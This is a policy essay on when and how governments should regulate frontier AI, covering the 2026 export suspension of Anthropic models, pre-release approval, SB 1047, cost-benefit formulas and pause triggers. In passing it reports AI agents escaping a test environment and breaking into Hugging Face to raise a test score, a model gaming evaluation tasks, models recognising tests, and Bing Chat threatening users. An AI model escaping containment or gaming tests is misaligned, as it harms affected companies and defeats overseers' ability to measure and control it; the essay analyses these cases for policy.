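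On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again to say that it no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the letters 18 days apart, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, drawing on CNBC's reporting, says this followed negotiations with the company.

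The suspension shows that officials can stop a model after its release. Within three days of the system card's publication, one official's letter had led to the worldwide withdrawal of a leading company's best models. The suspension is much weaker evidence that officials will stop the right model. They had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, so outsiders could not check the legal reasoning or the technical evidence. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the department had kept a fairly safe product from every customer for two and a half weeks.

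Such letters still matter because the department has since abandoned a more general approach. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November the department formally repealed a Biden administration export control on the weights of the most advanced models, having already said it would not enforce the rule.

### Approval before release

The United States does not officially require a licence to release an AI model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June says so explicitly, in a clause that *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers the most important in the order. But the administration has at least once decided when a company could release a model and to whom.

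The process starts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the United States' electronic spying and defends its secret networks. The agency tests a model's hacking ability on a classified benchmark. If the model scores high enough, the agency's director can designate it a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Developers cannot opt out of this assessment, and Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they may never learn the result.

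The government asks the developer to voluntarily give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). This is not a 30-day wait before public release. Just Security warns that the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

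OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through a process like this, before the details of the process were settled. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

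No law required OpenAI to agree. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Fable suspension two weeks earlier had shown every developer what might happen if it refused. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of the president, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the order. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that testing is voluntary, and that companies decide when to launch.

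Both descriptions can be accurate, because a request carries more weight when the same government has just used export controls on a competitor. It is harder to establish how the system works now, because the administration finished its testing framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. Even a company that knows these things may be unable to predict the decision on its next model.

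Requiring approval before release also misses dangers that arise earlier. In Zvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the commentator Andrew Curran objects that the policy slows the release of models but not their training, so the gap between public and internal models will widen. The Hugging Face attack supports his objection, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no one would have submitted it for approval.

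GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. Agents in OpenAI's tests regained internet access on 8 July, the same day Axios reported officials' approval. This doesn't prove the approval was a mistake, because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards for the tests. It later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Officials may have judged the public product correctly without knowing what was happening in OpenAI's internal tests.

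### The White House accord

The government's main response to the summer's incidents was voluntary as well. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, with a year-end deadline for the auditors.

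The accord gives companies about three months after signing to arrange audits, while Illinois's law will not require independent audits until January 2028. A voluntary agreement can move this fast because nobody has to vote on it and no company can be punished for breaking it. The short deadline could also produce weak audits. If a company misses the deadline or hires a friendly auditor, the government has no legal remedy under the accord.

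On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

| Federal action | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | System card, 9 June | 3 |
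| Executive order, 2 June | Announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 56 |
| Voluntary accord, 29 September | OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the attack, 21 July | 70 |
| Federal statute, none by 1 December | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | over 133 |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still reworking its main bill on frontier AI at the start of December. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on its response. The Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more oversight, but the new Congress does not begin until January.

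### Were the reactions fast enough?

An optimist can point to a fairly reassuring year. The models' hacking ability rose in recognisable stages, and OpenAI announced each one. The attacks exposed private data and created a lot of work for several companies, but none came close to causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI stopped its most dangerous experiments, held back a model and got faster at catching escapes. Officials restricted Fable 5 in three days. If later dangers also arrive in steps of this size, there may be time to learn from each before the next.

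A pessimist would reply that the damage stayed small for reasons unrelated to how quickly anyone reacted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score and did nothing beyond that. They had administrator-level access to part of the company's systems before OpenAI knew they had left their test environment. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more harm in the same three days, and OpenAI would have responded just as late.

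The pessimist is right about this attack, but the answer depends on how quickly a danger unfolds. A response works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

In the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about three days, OpenAI identified its own agents after 9 days and had stopped all work on the main model after 14. A 14-day response would be fast enough if a criminal group needed three months to make a virus with a model's help, provided that someone noticed, but too slow if an agent copied a model's weights to an outside server within an hour.

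The September escape suggests that OpenAI could now meet a much shorter deadline than in July, at least for incidents that its monitors detect. Detection is still the weak point, since Hugging Face revealed the year's worst attack before OpenAI knew about it, and OpenAI found many of the smaller ones only in a retrospective review. Officials have acted within days, but so far only on released models whose capabilities a company had already made public.

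## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is in

In 2026, companies and officials noticed several dangers late, which is a reason to adopt rules early. But a rule written before anyone understands the danger can do harm, and some people who take AI risk seriously would rather wait. Their objections are strongest against bans and long pauses, and weaker against rules that only require developers to test their models and report the results.

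### What can go wrong with an early rule

Lawmakers may regulate the wrong thing. Several laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) saw no solid evidence for the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, which a limit on training runs may not affect. Companies could also get around the limit by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently, as Nora Belrose predicted in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

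Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. How much its inaccuracy matters depends on what a developer must do when a model crosses a compute threshold. If the developer only has to register the model, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork, but if the developer has to stop work, a mistake may block a harmless model while a dangerous one goes ahead. A compute threshold is therefore good enough for deciding which companies must provide information, but not for deciding which models to ban.

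An early rule may also be hard to remove. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate about a pause, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He expected a pause to last because nobody can prove that a new model is safe, so no evidence would be good enough to end it. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, also became part of a plan to phase out nuclear energy completely, though for a different reason.

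Barnett's own examples also include moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). He also said that many kinds of AI regulation might be desirable. So far, governments have tended to soften their AI rules: the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses, New York cut its maximum penalties, and the US Commerce Department repealed its export control on model weights. But that record covers only a few years without a large disaster, and after one, lawmakers might pass rules that are much harder to undo.

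A more serious worry is that a worldwide ban could lead to tyranny. Belrose put the existential risk from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%, but thought a successful global pause would have a 30% to 40% chance of leading to tyranny, because enforcing it would probably require a global government. Manheim replied that a treaty with inspections is very different from an international body with military powers, and that countries have mostly contained nuclear weapons without a world government. Their disagreement matters very little for a state law about safety tests.

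Belrose also expected a pause to shift work to less careful people, because the researchers who cared least about safety would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years, and capabilities might jump when the pause ended. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps, because they leave little time to find and correct problems. Safety research would suffer too, since researchers could only test their ideas on old models.

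But at her rate, six months of better chips adds only about 15%, and two years adds about 74%. The danger comes mainly from a long pause that ends abruptly, and Manheim objected that nobody was proposing to pause development and then remove every limit. A rule that requires tests without stopping development doesn't let chip improvements build up unused. Companies also have less reason to move if a rule depends on where they sell. California's SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not have escaped it just by moving its offices.

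Rules can entrench large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over much more revenue. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small developers, though one of them might build a dangerous model. The exemption is probably worth that risk as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first at the leading companies, as they did in 2026.

Advocates of early rules may also lose credibility if nothing happens. *We're not ready*, the essay on pausing, lists the belief that advocates had "cried wolf" as one reason a pause might end too soon and lead to extraordinarily fast progress. Someone who correctly warns of a 1% risk will look wrong 99 times out of 100. Advocates can limit the damage by stating the probability, so that a year without a catastrophe does not refute them, and by choosing rules that are useful even in such years. An incident-reporting system, for example,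 is worth having even if every incident is small.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting models at all and argue that societies should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud later. They also think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because one failure can then do more damage. This is a good argument for stronger defences, but resilience also takes years to build. Hospitals and software companies need to know which attacks to prepare for, and they will often depend on AI developers to tell them.

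### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the bill's thresholds as $100 million and 10^26 computing operations for an original model, and $10 million for a modified version of someone else's model. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

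Developers would also have submitted safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. It would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

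OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Several members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of its sponsors, warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a gamble with public safety.

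In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill but agreed with its author that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

One of Newsom's reasons was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. The most alarming models of 2026 came from the leading companies, so a bill aimed at those companies would have had the right target. But Newsom's objection gets stronger with time. Barnett cited an estimate that, in computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months. If language models improve at that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 2024 model with about an eighth of the compute. SB 1047's threshold would therefore have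 needed regular updates.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. His reasoning makes sense for a model that chooses job applicants or handles medical records, where the harm depends on the use. Zvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if companies are free to build systems unsafely, nobody can enforce restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since it came from an internal test that a law based on customers' uses would not have covered.

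Newsom's remaining reason was a lack of evidence. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Much of that evidence arrived soon afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. By September 2026, OpenAI had put a model in its highest danger category for hacking. A governor considering the same bill today could not reasonably call the risk hypothetical.

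That doesn't prove the veto was a mistake. OpenAI could have shut down its agents in the summer of 2026 but did not realise it needed to, so SB 1047's shutdown requirement would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The damage was also much smaller than the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The bill's duty to submit a safety plan might have helped more, if someone at the attorney general's office had noticed that the plan did not cover agents breaking out of tests.

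The veto delayed California's rules by about a year, since SB 1047 would normally have taken effect in January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, but companies found it easier to accept. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the working group Newsom set up after the veto, defines evidence more broadly than his veto message did. It includes modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests, as well as observed harm. By that definition, there was more evidence in 2024 than SB 1047's opponents admitted.

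### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem Newsom faced the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected when the harm comes. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time.

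Waiting also may not produce good evidence. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise when they are being tested and exploit flaws in the tests more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If this continues, lawmakers who wait two years may have more test results, but those results may be less trustworthy than today's.

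Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, has argued for acting early, though the report itself makes no policy recommendations. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers people who think it is too soon to regulate human-level AI because it does not exist yet. Like Manheim, he points out that laws and treaties are slow to make, and he adds that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. Most AI researchers, himself included, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away. Because so much is at stake, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. His argument is a good reason to start work on a law, but it gives little guidance on what the law should require.

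Bommasani and colleagues published their paper five days before the veto. They wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal policy", because a law based on a poor understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They called for research on AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible.

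Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence leads lawmakers to neglect some risks. Researchers can easily measure whether a chatbot insults people, but not how it will change a society. There is no data on harms that have never happened. AI companies also fund much of the research and decide what to disclose. Other industries have called for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

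They also criticised Bommasani's group because five of its 17 members had not listed their ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but the argument could still be right.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, such as by requiring them to assess risks and keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk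 assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. In February 2025, they found that the United States had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several.

The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Bommasani's group also supported transparency requirements and thought a register of capable models might help. Bommasani and Stephen Casper later both helped write the 2026 international report. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether governments should make companies produce evidence now, or first pay for more research and seek agreement among experts.

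Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues concede that information from companies could later lead to stricter laws or lawsuits, but argue that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. A bigger weakness is that a process rule may prevent little by itself. An incident report can help prevent an attack only if someone reads it and is able to act on it.

### When an early rule is worth its cost

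A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to estimate. An early rule is worth having if

p × e × L > C + V

where p is the chance of a disaster before a later rule would bind, L is the loss from the disaster, e is the share of that loss the early rule would avert on average, C is the rule's cost, and V is the value of what lawmakers would learn by waiting.

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the rule would avert a fifth of the expected loss. If we would learn nothing by waiting, the rule is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is above 0.5%, since $10 billion is 0.5% of the $2 trillion the rule would save on average if the disaster were certain without it.

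An early rule can't prevent disasters that happen before it takes effect, so p should cover only the time between the early rule's start and the later rule's. If a law takes two years and lawmakers wait three years before starting, the early rule would help in years three to five. Suppose each generation of models has a 0.04% chance of causing a disaster, with three generations a year. Then p is about 0.36%, and the early rule is not quite worthwhile. If the chance is 0.4% per generation, p is about 3.5%, seven times the break-even level.

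The objections to early rules change the other numbers.

| Rule | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (e) | Value of waiting (V) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $10 billion | 20% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Mostly aimed at the wrong models | $10 billion | 2% | 0 | 5% |
| Hard to repeal | $10 billion | 20% | $60 billion | 3.5% |
| Reporting duties only | $0.5 billion | 2% | 0 | 0.25% |

In the third row, the rule has a 30% chance of proving useless once lawmakers can no longer repeal it, which would waste $200 billion over the following decades, so waiting would avoid an expected loss of $60 billion. In the last row, reporting duties avert only a tenth as much harm as the first rule, but they cost so little that a lower probability of disaster justifies them. If a rule drives developers to countries with weaker safeguards and makes a disaster more likely, e is negative and no probability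 can justify the rule.

The size of the disaster matters just as much. A $10 billion rule would cost more than it saved even if it were certain to prevent one catastrophe at the legal threshold of $1 billion. For extinction, L is so large that it justifies almost any rule under the formula that reduces the risk at all, so the formula is little help in choosing between rules.

The value of waiting, V, is often smaller than it seems, because lawmakers keep learning while a rule is in force. Waiting helps them use new evidence only if they could not change the rule later, or if the rule would stop the work that produces the evidence. If the rule requires developers to report information, V may even be negative, because lawmakers who wait will know less.

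Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this trade-off for a technology that raises productivity but may prove harmful, with society learning about the risks over time. Because scaling the technology back may be difficult once it is widespread, the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the potential harm is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society has more to lose from a mistake it can't undo. Companies that don't bear all the harm they cause will not choose the best pace, and applying one rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

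In that model, society learns by waiting. But some dangers only appear when people use a technology widely, and a regulator who limits its use may never discover them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator caps the scale at each date and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. The company may stay below the cap without penalty. If it does, it may have seen a reason for caution that the regulator missed, and society also benefits from its restraint.

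Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company learns and however its interests differ from society's. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The limit rises if the technology turns out to be safe, which partly answers Barnett's fear of a rule that never ends. The result depends on a regulator who can measure the scale of a technology and enforce a hard limit, and no government can yet do this for AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experiments.

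Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower growth leaves time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research, vaccines or new laws. An early rule that provides this time has a higher e in the break-even formula than its direct effects suggest.

### Can anyone rely on a warning shot?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows the public and lawmakers the danger. People who expect one before any catastrophe have an attractive reason to wait, because the event would provide the missing evidence and the political support for a strict law while most of the damage could still be avoided.

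There are good reasons to expect some warning, and governments can move fast after an accident, as Germany did after Fukushima. Weak AI systems tend to misbehave before strong ones do. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but as a chatbot in a web browser, it could not carry out its threats. Belrose expected gradual progress by default, with each system only modestly more powerful than the last, which would let developers correct mistakes while they were still small. The attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage and led OpenAI to pause some of its training, is fairly consistent with this view.

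But a warning has to come early enough. Suppose that warnings arrive at random at a rate of w a year and catastrophes at a rate of c, and that lawmakers need T years after a warning to put a rule in force. If the two kinds of event are independent, the chance that a warning comes in time is

w / (w + c) × exp(−cT)

Lawmakers who wait for a warning will act in time only if the warning comes before any catastrophe and no catastrophe happens while they are working on the law. With a warning every two years on average, a catastrophe every twenty and a law that takes two years, the chance of both is 82%, so they will be too late 18% of the time. That rises to 35% if only one warning in four persuades them to act. If they start now, they will be too late about 10% of the time. These rates are invented, and it is probably too hopeful to assume that warnings and catastrophes are independent, because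 an AI system able to cause a catastrophe may also be better at hiding its earlier misbehaviour.

People may never hear about a warning, either. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Without a duty to report, a company can have an alarming near miss and fix the immediate fault without telling anyone outside the company.

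Even a public warning may be misread. Casper and colleagues point out that *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A near miss can reassure people in the same way, because nothing terrible happened. After the Hugging Face attack, observers disagreed about whether they had seen a preview of an AI takeover or just bad training and weak security. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by December.

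A warning might also make lawmakers act too fast. In the weeks after a frightening event, they may ban whatever caused it and overlook a more dangerous system of another kind. They may also pass the kind of permanent restriction Barnett feared. People who most want to avoid a badly designed law therefore have a reason to want incident reporting, and perhaps a draft law, in place before the warning comes.

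## Writing rules for models that do not exist yet

Lawmakers who want a rule ready before a dangerous model exists usually make the rule conditional. Developers carry on as before until a model meets the condition, and must then stop or add safeguards.

### The conditional pause

In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at an AI laboratory argued for a conditional pause instead of an immediate ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers would test each model after training it. If a model reached a set level of danger, they would have to stop improving capabilities until they could show that the harm would not occur. One trigger the researcher suggested was a model that could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without people, with 80% reliability. The pause would begin before models became that dangerous, because such a model would probably still fail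 the whole task if it could not do a fifth of the subtasks.

This has several advantages over stopping at once. Safety researchers get to study stronger models before the pause. People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree not to build something very dangerous. Companies don't have to give up anything they already do. The pause might also last longer, since clear evidence of danger would increase the political will to keep it.

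A conditional pause is harder to explain than a ban, though, and easier to game. The researcher thought the leading companies were unlikely to game the tests in the short term, because they cared at least a little about safety. The researcher may have been right about the companies, but by 2026 the models themselves were gaming tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

Holden Karnofsky was gloomier but reached a similar compromise. In *We're not ready* he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately pause work on better chips and algorithms as well as larger models. He expected campaigners to get something weaker, and wasn't sure it would help. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress would probably be good, even if it left out chips and algorithms, but that an executive order with patchy enforcement and a good chance of being cancelled by the next president would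 be bad.

Karnofsky therefore supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises in advance to pause if a model crosses a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He thought laws would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own policies. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

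He later called promises of this kind "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a known virus, then its developer must have filters that block such help and security that keeps criminals from stealing the weights. Lawmakers can write such a rule years ahead, because it doesn't depend on when the model arrives. The rule is hardest to follow when a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, because the company must then choose between keeping its promise and keeping its place in the market.

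### What happened to the voluntary version

Anthropic's original policy set conditions for a pause, and readers of Karnofsky's essay argued about how firm that commitment was. One pointed out that it was in large bold type on the second page. Another replied that the quoted passages gave neither the length of a pause nor the conditions for ending it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so a company can nearly always say it lacks such a lead.

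Anthropic still exercises some restraint. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time.

MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Senator Adam Schiff's view that voluntary safeguards won't last because there is too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem." Anthropic's new policy fits his explanation. A law would help because a company that stopped would know its domestic rivals had to stop under the same conditions.

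### What sets the rule off

Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before a model exists. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the count covers both the original training run and any later substantial modification. That partly answers the complaint that companies now gain much of a model's ability after its initial training. But the count leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs and the tools people build around it.

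The bill then sorted developers by size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July version, every developer above the compute threshold had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The revenue and spending test spares small companies the expense of the framework and audit, and accountants can check whether a company meets it.

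However, a developer's revenue or spending is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, from June, exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A company could raise billions from investors, keep its best model for its own research, and have almost no revenue. Spending tests also miss people who modify someone else's model, which can cost only a few hundred dollars.

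Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead of models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that, under her proposal, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress and renewed every ten years. At the recent rate, about 74 models would take the lead during one charter, so the charter would be of little use without frequent checks. Jayapal proposes that executives certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and that high-risk systems get federal approval before release.

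A capability trigger is closer to the harm, but it is only as good as the test used to measure the capability. A rule can also respond to the rate of improvement, which is useful when nobody knows what level is dangerous. Suppose, as before, that danger begins at a time horizon of 1,000 hours and that the best model is at 16 hours. The gap is about six doublings, or two years at four months per doubling. Limiting progress to one doubling every six months would extend this to three years. The extra year is about as long as California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force.

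No government has a reliable way to measure how fast AI is advancing yet. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from two House members, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, track how well models do AI research without people. CAISI's evaluators could also ask developers how much of their models' research no human had reviewed. But MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that companies could decline to take part. Even honest measurements depend on the tasks used. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% in January only because the tasks had changed, and a regulator enforcing a limit could have mistaken the rise for a breach.

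| Trigger | Main advantage | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training | A dangerous model appears below the threshold |
| Spending, revenue or valuation | Spares small companies | A dangerous model comes from an exempt company |
| Measured capability | Closest to the harm | A model causes an incident with an ability it supposedly lacked |
| Rate of improvement | Works without a known danger level | Scores obey the limit while untested abilities grow faster |

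### Before training, internal use or release

Only a check before training can prevent a theft or escape during training, but at that point there is no model to test. The regulator can examine the developer's security, its plans and its previous model, and has to forecast the rest. If trained models regularly turn out more capable than the developer predicted, the check isn't working. The anonymous researcher preferred to test after training for this reason.

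A check before internal use gives evaluators a real model to test before the company relies on it to design the next one. Companies could weaken this check by arguing about when "use" begins, since they constantly run unfinished models for training and testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a rule that covered only ordinary office use would not have applied.

Amodei's November outline covers both of these stages. He proposes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. The wait would give testers two or three more months, and the handicap to researchers would be modest: if time horizons double every four months, they would be working with a model that had about 60% to 70% of the newest one's horizon.

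Most proposals would check a model before release, when it is finished and its developer has a strong reason to cooperate. One sign that this approach is failing would be a growing gap between the models the public can use and those companies run internally.

### Who does the testing

The developer knows its model best, can test it every day, and loses money if it fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers that the companies choose. If outsiders keep finding dangers that a developer's own tests missed, the developer shouldn't be the one to judge whether its model is safe.

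Licensed private evaluators are the usual compromise. A new under secretary of commerce would have licensed them under the July FRONTIER Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. He adds, in a press release copied by Capitol Releases, that the verifiers must be accountable for real-world outcomes.

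Competition could also make evaluators more lenient. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic has shown Congress a confidential draft bill that lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Such a clause stops a company from paying only for a pass, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company. Warning signs would include developers switching evaluators after a bad report and an evaluator that had never failed anyone. A regulator could prevent much of this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on the industry.

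The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But if the agency has too few testers, it will either make developers wait or rush approvals. Suppose each of the five companies finishes three important models a year and each test occupies one team for six weeks. The agency then needs 90 team-weeks a year, or about two teams. Testing four internal versions of each model as well would take about 360 more team-weeks, or seven extra teams.

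Changing the tester doesn't make the tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the specific test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that adding tools and multiple agents makes results vary for more reasons, and called the situation "a mess" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A rule should therefore treat a pass as a finding limited to the conditions tested, and require another test when the tools or the number of agents change.

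### Disclosure, safeguards or a halt

Disclosure is the least burdensome consequence, so a false alarm does little harm. Disclosure fails if nobody acts on the reports.

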